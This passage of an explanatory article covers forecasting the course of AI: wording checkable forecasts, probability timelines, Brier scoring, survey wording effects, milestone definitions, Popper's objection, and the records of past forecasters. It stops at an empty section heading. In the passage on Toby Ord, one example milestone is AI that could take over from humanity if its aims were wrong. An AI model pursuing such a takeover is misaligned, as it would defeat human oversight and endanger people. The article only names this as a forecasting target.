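# Predicting the long-term course of AI, and forming and updating a forecast of one's own

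## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, when, and how it will affect society. Forecasts come from surveys of researchers, websites where the public posts probabilities, models that extrapolate computing power and other trends, and individuals who weigh all of these to make their own estimates. Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people across nearly all cognitive work. People who follow the subject closely disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and some doubt that anyone knows enough for such dates to mean much.

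Forecasters disagree partly about AI itself and partly about what their terms mean. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that differing definitions explain some of the spread, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A forecaster's first job is therefore to state the forecast so that later events could show whether it was good or bad.

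### Five things to predict

The least demanding forecast is one of direction, a prediction only of whether something will increase or decrease. For example, someone might predict that AI will do more kinds of work in ten years than it does now, or that a given level of ability will cost less. Such a forecast is roughly right if the direction is correct on most of the measures the forecaster named beforehand. It can still be wrong, since AI research has gone through "winters" in which progress slowed. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another.

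The predicted order in which abilities arrive can be right even when every date is ten years off, so it can be checked separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated, among other things, when each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to coding a payment website, would become feasible for AI. Sorting the tasks by estimated date gives a predicted order, which can be checked by counting how many of the 741 possible pairs of tasks arrive in that order. A random ordering would get about half the pairs right, so "roughly predicted" has to mean clearly more than half, say three in four.

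A forecast of the rate is a prediction of how fast some measured quantity will change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on how well AI had done more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if the trend lasts, AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The failure rate would be four times as high at the bottom of that range (12%) as at the top (3%), which matters a good deal to an employer deciding whether somebody must check the output.

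The margin of error allowed in a forecast should be small compared with the change the forecaster expects. For quantities that grow by multiplication, people often call a forecast roughly right if it lands within a factor of two, but over short periods that margin is too wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an example from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours. Under the factor-of-two standard, the forecast would count as roughly right even if the figure rose only to 1.7 hours.

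Predicted dates of milestones get the most attention. A fair test of a date considers both whether the event falls within the forecaster's range and how large the error is relative to the lead time. An error of five years is good for a forecast made 25 years ahead, but it makes a forecast made three years ahead useless.

Effects on society are the hardest to forecast in a form that can be checked. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, uses statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. For AI's impact by 2040, the experts gave on average a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. A forecast within one level of the outcome would count as roughly right, although people would have to judge which level AI had reached.

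AI's effects also lag behind its abilities by an unknown amount of time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when society begins to change measurably. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after first adoption, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

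### A probability for every date

A credence is the probability a person gives to a statement, from 0 to 1. A person's credences for "the milestone arrives by the end of year X", for every X, give a probability distribution over dates, which people in the field call a timeline. Here is an invented timeline for an AI milestone, as of the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
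|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 10% | 44% |
| 2031 | 8% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 82% |
| 2046–2060 | 8% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

In one person's forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive, the single most likely year, called the mode, is 2028. This person still thinks it 78% likely that 2028 will end without the milestone. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2031. The 80% interval runs from 2028, when the chance reaches 10%, to 2060, when it reaches 90%. It extends three years before the median and 29 years after it. This asymmetry, called right skew, is normal for such forecasts, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. The forecast has no average date, because part of the remaining 10% is the chance that the milestone never arrives.

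The researchers' pooled answers have the same shape. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that they give machines a 20% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110. The 20% date is 16 years before the median, and the 80% date is 63 years after it.

Readers of published forecasts need to know which of these numbers they are reading. In October 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with March 2028 to October 2036 in brackets. The detailed breakdown under Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives the bracketed dates as the 25% and 75% points, so half the probability lies outside them, though the range could be mistaken for an 80% interval. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money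 market that copies the question, shows an expected (mean) date of 2036. That date could be later because different people bet there, but a mean is also later than a median when a distribution has a long right tail.

### Keeping score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives statements a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them come true. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. If 30% of bills in some parliament become law, a person who gives every bill a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which bills will pass.

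The Brier score penalises that kind of emptiness as well as bad calibration. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to statement i, and oᵢ is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an AI model will pass a named test this year, a 70% chance that the legislature will pass a licensing law for large AI models this year, and a 20% chance that a named AI company will report lower revenue than last year. A model passes the test, the licensing law does not pass, and the company's revenue rises.

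| Statement | Credence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the test | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Licensing law passes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Revenue falls | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The mean is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18, a little better than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of the total comes from one confident miss, the 70% forecast on the law. If that forecast had been 60%, the mean would have been about 0.14.

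Scoring by the squared gap also rewards honesty. If a person's real credence is p and they announce q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². They can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so shading the number to sound bold or prudent makes their expected score worse.

A timeline can be scored in the same way. The invented one above gives a 22% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and a 44% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the squared gaps are about 0.05 and 0.19. But one event settles every row of the table, so even a lifetime of forecasting the date of AGI yields roughly one data point. Anyone who wants to test their judgement about AI has to make many smaller forecasts that come due sooner.

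### How wording moves the answer

The best evidence on wording comes from the group AI Impacts, whose researcher Katja Grace ran surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each of the first three the team put what looks like one question in two ways. One version concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply. Both versions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

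| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. The right-hand column should therefore not lag the left by 69 years or more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) already showed this gap among the 352 respondents to the 2016 round, and it has persisted in a much larger sample.

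Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the versions. Only the "every task" question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before the "every occupation" question, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date. If so, it isn't clear which version better reflects what researchers believe, because the example may correct a hasty answer or may mislead people.

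A second wording effect comes from whether the question asks for a year or a probability. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied years, while the other half did the reverse. For "every task", those who supplied years reached 50% after 17 years, and those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. In the raw answers in Adamczewski, the median respondent asked to name a year for 50% said 20 years from now, but the median respondent asked for the probability 20 years from now said 30%.

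According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tested its questions on people who explained aloud how they understood the words, and it has kept the rival wordings on purpose because earlier rounds showed how sensitive the answers are to wording. Careless drafting therefore doesn't explain the difference in answers. Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations into one distribution, with 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, and advises against quoting the median year alone. The pooling is debatable because it averages two answers that cannot both be right, but it stops a writer from choosing the more convenient one. Adamczewski found that the earlier "every task" figure has had far more coverage.

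Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of forecasters made up largely of people early in their AI careers. Half of them expected AI to meet the "every task" definition by 2030, while the published researchers gave 2047 for the same definition.

### What the milestones require

The word AGI covers targets of very different difficulty. The table compares the definitions behind several much-quoted forecasts. The last two rows come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

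| Milestone | Human yardstick | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every task" (AI Impacts surveys) | Human workers, all tasks | Included | Cheaper than people |
| "General AI" (Metaculus) | Conversation, exam questions, coding problems | One model-car kit | None |
| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | At most five times human labour |
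| Automated Coder | A leading AI company's software engineers | Excluded | Whatever the company would accept |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts, virtually all cognitive tasks | Excluded | None stated |

Definitions also differ between surveys that look alike. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines only to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Machines could meet that definition without doing roughly the hardest tenth of tasks, and most of the difficulty of an "every task" definition lies in those tasks.

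Metaculus comes closest to a test that an outsider could run. One unified system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a set of exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts settles the question. Because the criteria are so specific, a system might meet all of them and still be unable to do an office job. Sarma and colleagues suspect that criteria of this sort lead to earlier dates on such sites, because narrow criteria are easier to meet. Metaculus also has an easier question about a "weakly general" system. In October 2026, the median forecast for that question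 was September 2027, three years before the date for the full version.

LEAP settles the question differently, counting AGI as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it has. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median year of 2050 from its experts, but that median assumes the panel will agree before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median date as defined above falls somewhere in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different people. A footnote to the same article also describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the definition itself.

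### Forecasts that assume nothing slows AI down

LEAP's 2050 is a conditional forecast, which is a probability or date that holds only if something else is true. A forecast may also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a condition that is easier to overlook. The AI Futures Project said in 2026 that its dates assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied the opposite, and the forecasters admitted that some of them had assumed one thing while others had hardly thought about it.

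Choosing between a conditional and an unconditional forecast can shift a date by years. Suppose a person gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2032 if nothing slows development and 25% if something does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.25, or just under 50%. A student choosing a degree needs this unconditional figure. A legislator considering a slowdown needs the two conditional figures, because the difference between them is the forecaster's estimate of how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of reaching the milestone by 2032.

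Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If the condition isn't met, the forecast lapses and nobody learns whether it was right. A condition such as "as fast as is technically feasible" is never quite met in any year, so a forecaster whose date passes without the predicted event can always blame some delay. An observable condition prevents this excuse, for example that no law in force in the United States or China caps the computing power used to train a model.

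### Predicting the panel instead of the world

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, gave panellists three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability.

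The probability that progress will be rapid is different from the share of the panel expected to call it rapid. A panellist who sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will call it rapid, and thinks nobody will otherwise, would answer 23%. So would a panellist who gives rapid progress no chance, but who is sure that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The expected share is r × a + (1 − r) × b, where r is the probability the panellist gives to rapid progress, a is the share of the panel who would recognise it, and b is the share who would see it where it was absent. If r is 20%, a is 90% and b is 10%, the expected share is 26%. Nobody can work back from the 26% to the 20% without knowing a and b, which the survey did not collect.

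The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, under which the first panellist should answer 23%, but under absolute error the same panellist should answer zero. Few people work this out partway through a long questionnaire, and at least one respondent later admitted misreading the question. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its text, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives the result as the share of panellists who will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

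The institute chose this design because no referee can declare progress "rapid", but it can count votes in 2030 and reward people for predicting the count. The AGI question of 2026 keeps that advantage and avoids the confusion, because panellists gave the probability of a single event, that a majority would agree. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel's judgement, but this does little harm as long as people trust the panel to recognise AGI when it arrives.

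### Vague milestones and measurable ones

A vote is one way to deal with a vague milestone. The philosopher Toby Ord instead defends the vagueness, comparing AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain ahead. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually until they can see only ten metres, and later it thins again, so they cannot say at which step they entered the cloud. The idea of being in the cloud is still useful, because it leads them to pack ropes. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is likewise useful for planning from a distance, but unhelpful for arguing about whether we have reached it once we are close.

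Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that brings civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One critic replied that these examples differ a lot and that each is vague, so people will dispute for years whether any of them has happened. The critic wanted measurable milestones to ground the debate.

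Ord answered that a measurable substitute, such as the date when AI can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, shifts the difficulty to other questions. A person who wants to know how long is left to make AI safe must also forecast how that date relates to the one they care about. They will also concentrate on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay human because a person must be legally responsible, which has no bearing on the danger.

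Both arguments have merit, and how much weight each deserves depends on how far away the milestone is. If people disagree for three years about whether it has been reached, that hardly affects a forecast whose 80% interval spans thirty years, but it makes a dispute between 2028 and 2029 impossible to settle. The critic's case is therefore stronger when a forecaster thinks the milestone is near, and some commentators already count the best current systems as AGI.

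When a milestone's arrival is a matter of opinion, nobody can show that a forecast of it was wrong, so the forecaster can't learn from mistakes. A workable compromise is to keep the vague target for planning, attach two or three measurable milestones to it, and write down how likely the target would be once each milestone had been reached. Forecasters can then score their predictions of the milestones, and others can challenge the stated link between the milestones and the target.

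### A checklist for a usable question

- Say whether the subject is what AI can do, how widely people use it, or what it has done to society.
- Name the human yardstick (typical worker, good professional, best expert), the share of tasks, and whether physical work counts.
- Set limits on cost and on the failure rate.
- Give a closing date, and say who decides and on what evidence, including what happens if the chosen test disappears.
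- State any condition in terms that an outsider can observe, or make the forecast unconditional.
- Ask for a probability of the event itself, and keep other people's opinions of it for a separate question.
- Answer twice, once by naming years for 10%, 50% and 90% and once by naming probabilities for fixed years, and reconcile the two before writing anything down.
- Leave room for "never".

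## Whether anything can be forecast decades ahead

Even a precisely worded question about 2050 may be one that nobody can answer better than chance. The philosopher Karl Popper thought, on logical grounds, that no method could predict the course of history. Others have checked how many old forecasts came true, and found some skill at 25 years or more on certain subjects and very little on others.

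### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and predict its course from them, as many Marxists thought they could. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines his refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
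2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

Popper's argument that the course of history can't be predicted depends almost entirely on the claim that future scientific knowledge can't be predicted. His reason was that fully predicting a discovery would mean already having made it. Anyone who had predicted the contents of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity in 1900 would have had the theory five years early.

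The contents of future discoveries do seem unpredictable, but forecasters seldom need to know them. A mathematician can be confident that somebody will find a larger prime than any known today within twenty years, without being able to name it. Limits can be predictable too. No probe launched now will reach the nearest star by 2030, whatever anyone learns about propulsion, because light takes more than four years to get there. And a rate can hold fairly steady while its causes change, as when crop yields rise for decades through better seed, then fertiliser, then machinery.

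In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) argued that Popper's critique goes too far, and discussed which kinds of long-range prediction look possible and how to study them falsifiably. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he meant his refutation to apply to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. That extent varies a great deal. For example, everyone who will be over 30 in 2056 is already alive, so forecasting how many of them there will be depends much less on future science than forecasting how they will earn a living.

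A common reply to Popper is that astronomers and climatologists do predict far ahead. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay defending Popper's argument, addresses this objection. Astronomy is a weak counterexample because the motion of planets doesn't depend on what people learn. Climate is a better one because future temperatures depend on what people invent and burn. Climate scientists therefore give a separate projection for each emissions path, the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed.

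His argument still has force against anyone who forecasts from rates of progress. Such a forecaster assumes that unknown discoveries will keep arriving about as fast, and mattering about as much, as before. A forecaster in 1930 who extended the trend in the power of explosives would have missed the atomic bomb, because chemists and physicists didn't discover nuclear fission until the end of 1938. The argument has less force against someone who gives a discovery a 30% chance by 2040, since that person doesn't claim to know what the discovery will be. Logic alone can't establish whether such probabilities are any good, so we need evidence to judge them.

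### Why old forecasts teach so little

There is little evidence on whether anything can be forecast decades ahead. Defenders of long-range forecasting tend to list a few old predictions that look prescient, and critics list a few that failed badly. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a proper count of how forecasts made ten or more years ahead had turned out. He found that he could learn little from the counts available.

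Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to advance by 2000 from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a program that only plays superb chess would count. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. To score a prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, researchers had to guess the number from figures for other years.

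Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few people recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend or polling educated people, would have predicted for the same questions, so a reader can't tell whether accurate forecasts came from skill or from easy questions. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody involved in even the best-known exercises seems to have gone back to check the forecasts. Where one method did better than another, researchers usually couldn't tell why, because they hadn't run a randomised trial.

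Fye and co-authors (2013) scored a large collection of technology forecasts and found that long-term ones did worse than random guessing, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney reports in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). The result depends on how random guessing is defined. If a question offers three answers (a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same), a random guesser gets about a third of such questions right. A forecast that some invention will exist by 1990 comes with no list of answers, so the researcher has to decide how likely it was to come true by luck. If the researcher assumes a 50% chance, a forecaster who names ten bold inventions and gets four right looks worse than chance, although ten inventions picked at random from the science fiction of the day would probably have done much worse.

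Muehlhauser paid for a follow-up to that study, limited to long-range forecasts, but found neither study's chance model convincing. The finding that forecasts were less accurate over longer horizons is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a chance model.

### The hundred innovations of *The Year 2000*

One famous set of forecasts comes with something like a probability. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" down to "what were they thinking?" In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser reports that about 45% had an average rating good enough to count as accurate.

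The judges rated cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers highest. They rated human hibernation (both short and long), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence lowest. Missing knowledge, Popper's obstacle, explains only some of these failures. Nobody learned how to make people hibernate, but engineers did know how to excavate with nuclear explosives, and fallout and public opposition did more to stop them than a lack of knowledge did.

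Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. This might mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser reads it as real confidence, because they separately listed 25 "less likely" possibilities and described them as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which is a range of 17% to 83%. The hundred items on the main list should therefore all have probabilities above 83%.

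On this reading, if they gave each item a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or about 0.47. That is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. A hit rate of 45% may still be respectable for a list of inventions drawn up 33 years in advance. Without a poll of other experts from 1967, we can't tell how obvious the hits were at the time.

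### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best data on how accuracy changes with the horizon. From 1984 to 2003 he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, most of them for the next five years or less. The experts' accuracy declined towards chance at longer horizons but, as Tarsney points out, remained significantly better than chance, even though people often cite the results as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock himself wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, apart from the painfully obvious and the occasional lucky hit. His later and better-known tournaments can't settle the matter, because most of their questions resolved within six months.

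*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores a small set of 25-year forecasts from the older project that came due in 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions break away. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing in 25 years, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

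These are the Brier scores. The "base rate" rows show what a person would have scored by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody knew that share beforehand.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
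| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All the scores are low because the events are rare, so the usual benchmark of 0.25 is not useful here. The scores also rise with the horizon, partly because more events have had time to happen. Comparing them with the base-rate row accounts for both effects. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had about half the error of the base-rate forecast. On borders, both kinds of forecaster had about a third less error than the base rate at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

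The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the 25-year cases that happened and 9% to those that did not. Their knowledge was fairly simple. One explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but were deterred by strong forces, and that sanctions could not overcome nationalist passions in South Asia and North Korea. The same specialist said that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea held one in 2006. Border specialists had no comparable advantage over other educated people.

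This is evidence of foresight over 25 years, but it comes from very little history. Every nuclear "yes" in the data belongs to one of three countries. Tetlock and colleagues checked how fragile the result was by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If somebody had used nuclear weapons in combat between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have done worse than everyone else on that question, because they had put the chance at 5% and the others had put it at 13%. Nobody did, which is what both groups thought most likely, and one run of history isn't enough to tell whether the specialists' estimate was more accurate or they were just lucky.

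The forecasters also made an arithmetical mistake that is easy to avoid. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance every five years therefore becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. For longer periods, forecasters who began with 10% or more tended to give figures below the formula's, apparently because they stayed too close to their first number. The formula assumes a constant risk. Someone who expects the risk to fall has a good reason to go lower, but should be able to explain why. The average of the forecasters' answers also beat most individuals, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

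Beyond that horizon the evidence stops. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made a century or more ahead.

### The dispute over futurists

Forecasts about borders and bombs are only loosely related to forecasts about technology, whose record is disputed. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, was defending the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics had replied that people are bad at foreseeing such things. Karnofsky answered them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they thought a lot about technology but were famous for entertaining stories, so the choice did not favour people who had been right.

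The consultancy Arb Research gathered about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, ignored the novels, and scored every prediction it could find. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's hit rate leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, and the rate in the last column counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
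|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's predictions were impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, a crewed expedition would be in the works, and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air. Heinlein made 17 "difficult" predictions that clearly resolved, and he got one right.

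A software engineer who scored a different group reached a much bleaker conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. He could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or were mostly about dates still to come.

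The handling of near misses can't explain a gap this large. Counting them all as wrong lowers the three novelists' combined rate from 44% to 37%, and the engineer agreed that they still did much better than his futurists. A more important difference is that the two studies graded different people. Several of the engineer's subjects applied one big idea, such as ever-accelerating progress, to every field they discussed.

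The scorers also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as right a remark that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well" find its fullest use. The engineer would have excluded it because nothing could show it to be false. Most of the novelists' predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The study therefore gives some idea of whether these writers foresaw the right things, but almost none of whether they could predict the timing, which is a serious gap for anyone forecasting a date.

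Kurzweil is the only person both sides discuss, and they disagree about how to combine the ratings of his predictions. Volunteers had rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky counted all the votes together and reported that 52% were "false" and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The engineer averaged the votes on each prediction and found only three whose average rounded to "true". When raters disagree, averaging pulls a prediction toward the middle of the scale. This reduces the number of clear failures as well as clear successes, and just 32 of the 105 averaged out as plainly false. Kurzweil does badly by either method, although Karnofsky still called his overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

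A forecaster's score also depends heavily on who does the grading. Admirers of Kurzweil quote an accuracy of 86%, while the engineer got 7% from the same list. In a small test described in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade the predictions in one Asimov article using Arb's three grades. The model gave the same grade as Arb on seven of ten matched predictions and was generally harsher.

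Karnofsky says that past forecasters were overconfident, but that this doesn't mean they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That description fits Kahn and Wiener well, since a reader in 1967 who had cut their 90% probability to 45% would have had a useful list of predictions. It doesn't fit the futurists with hit rates under 10%, and it fits the novelists only if one accepts Arb's generous reading of vague remarks.

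He also expects today's forecasts of AI to do better than the novelists' guesses, because people have spent thousands of hours on them and state their uncertainty in numbers. The engineer was unimpressed, because hours of work and stated probabilities add little if the answer depends on one guessed input. He thought deep knowledge of the subject matters more, and pointed to internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that correctly predicted the importance of the web browser. But he picked those examples from memory, which favours people who turned out to be right. Knowing a subject well sometimes doesn't help at all, as with Tetlock's border specialists.

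### What has been predictable

Forecasts of large totals that change slowly have the best record. Muehlhauser's review includes a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. It also includes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual level was about 370. Both quantities depend on the behaviour of billions of people, so no single decision moves them much. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener had already judged broad long-term trends far easier to project than sequences of unique events.

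Totals that depend on a few governments are harder to forecast. A 1967 forecast predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, to 370,000 megawatts. The implied starting figure of about 3,700 megawatts fits only nuclear plants, and nuclear capacity ended up at a third of the forecast or less. Measured trends in a technology's cost or performance are somewhere in between in difficulty, and the error grows the further ahead the forecast looks.

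It has been easier to foresee what a technology will do than how people will respond to it. Arb sorted the three novelists' predictions into those purely about technical capability and those about how technology interacts with the economy or culture. Excluding unclear cases, 51% of the capability predictions were right (110 of 216), compared with 35% of the rest (61 of 173). The pattern also holds for each writer separately. The marks are subjective, but it is hard to see why a biased marker would favour one category.

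Predicting no change is also usually accurate where change is rare. Most countries that could have built a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022 did not, and most disputed borders did not change. Skilled forecasters improved on this prediction by identifying the few cases most at risk of change, and for nuclear weapons they could do this 25 years ahead.

Forecasts have the worst record on single events that depend on timing and a handful of people. The collapse of the Soviet Union surprised most of the people who studied the country for a living. Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can beat chance at predicting which party will hold a majority two elections from now, even in a stable democracy with many past elections to study.

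## Forecasts of AI made decades in advance

The arrival of human-level AI is a single event that depends on discoveries nobody can describe beforehand, and forecasters have done worst on events of that kind. Researchers have predicted dates for it since the 1950s, and the early dates all passed without it. However, some forecasts made around 2000 gave dates in the late 2020s, and these now look much better than most people expected at the time. The people who made them may have been skilled or may have been the lucky few among many who guessed.

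### The early optimists

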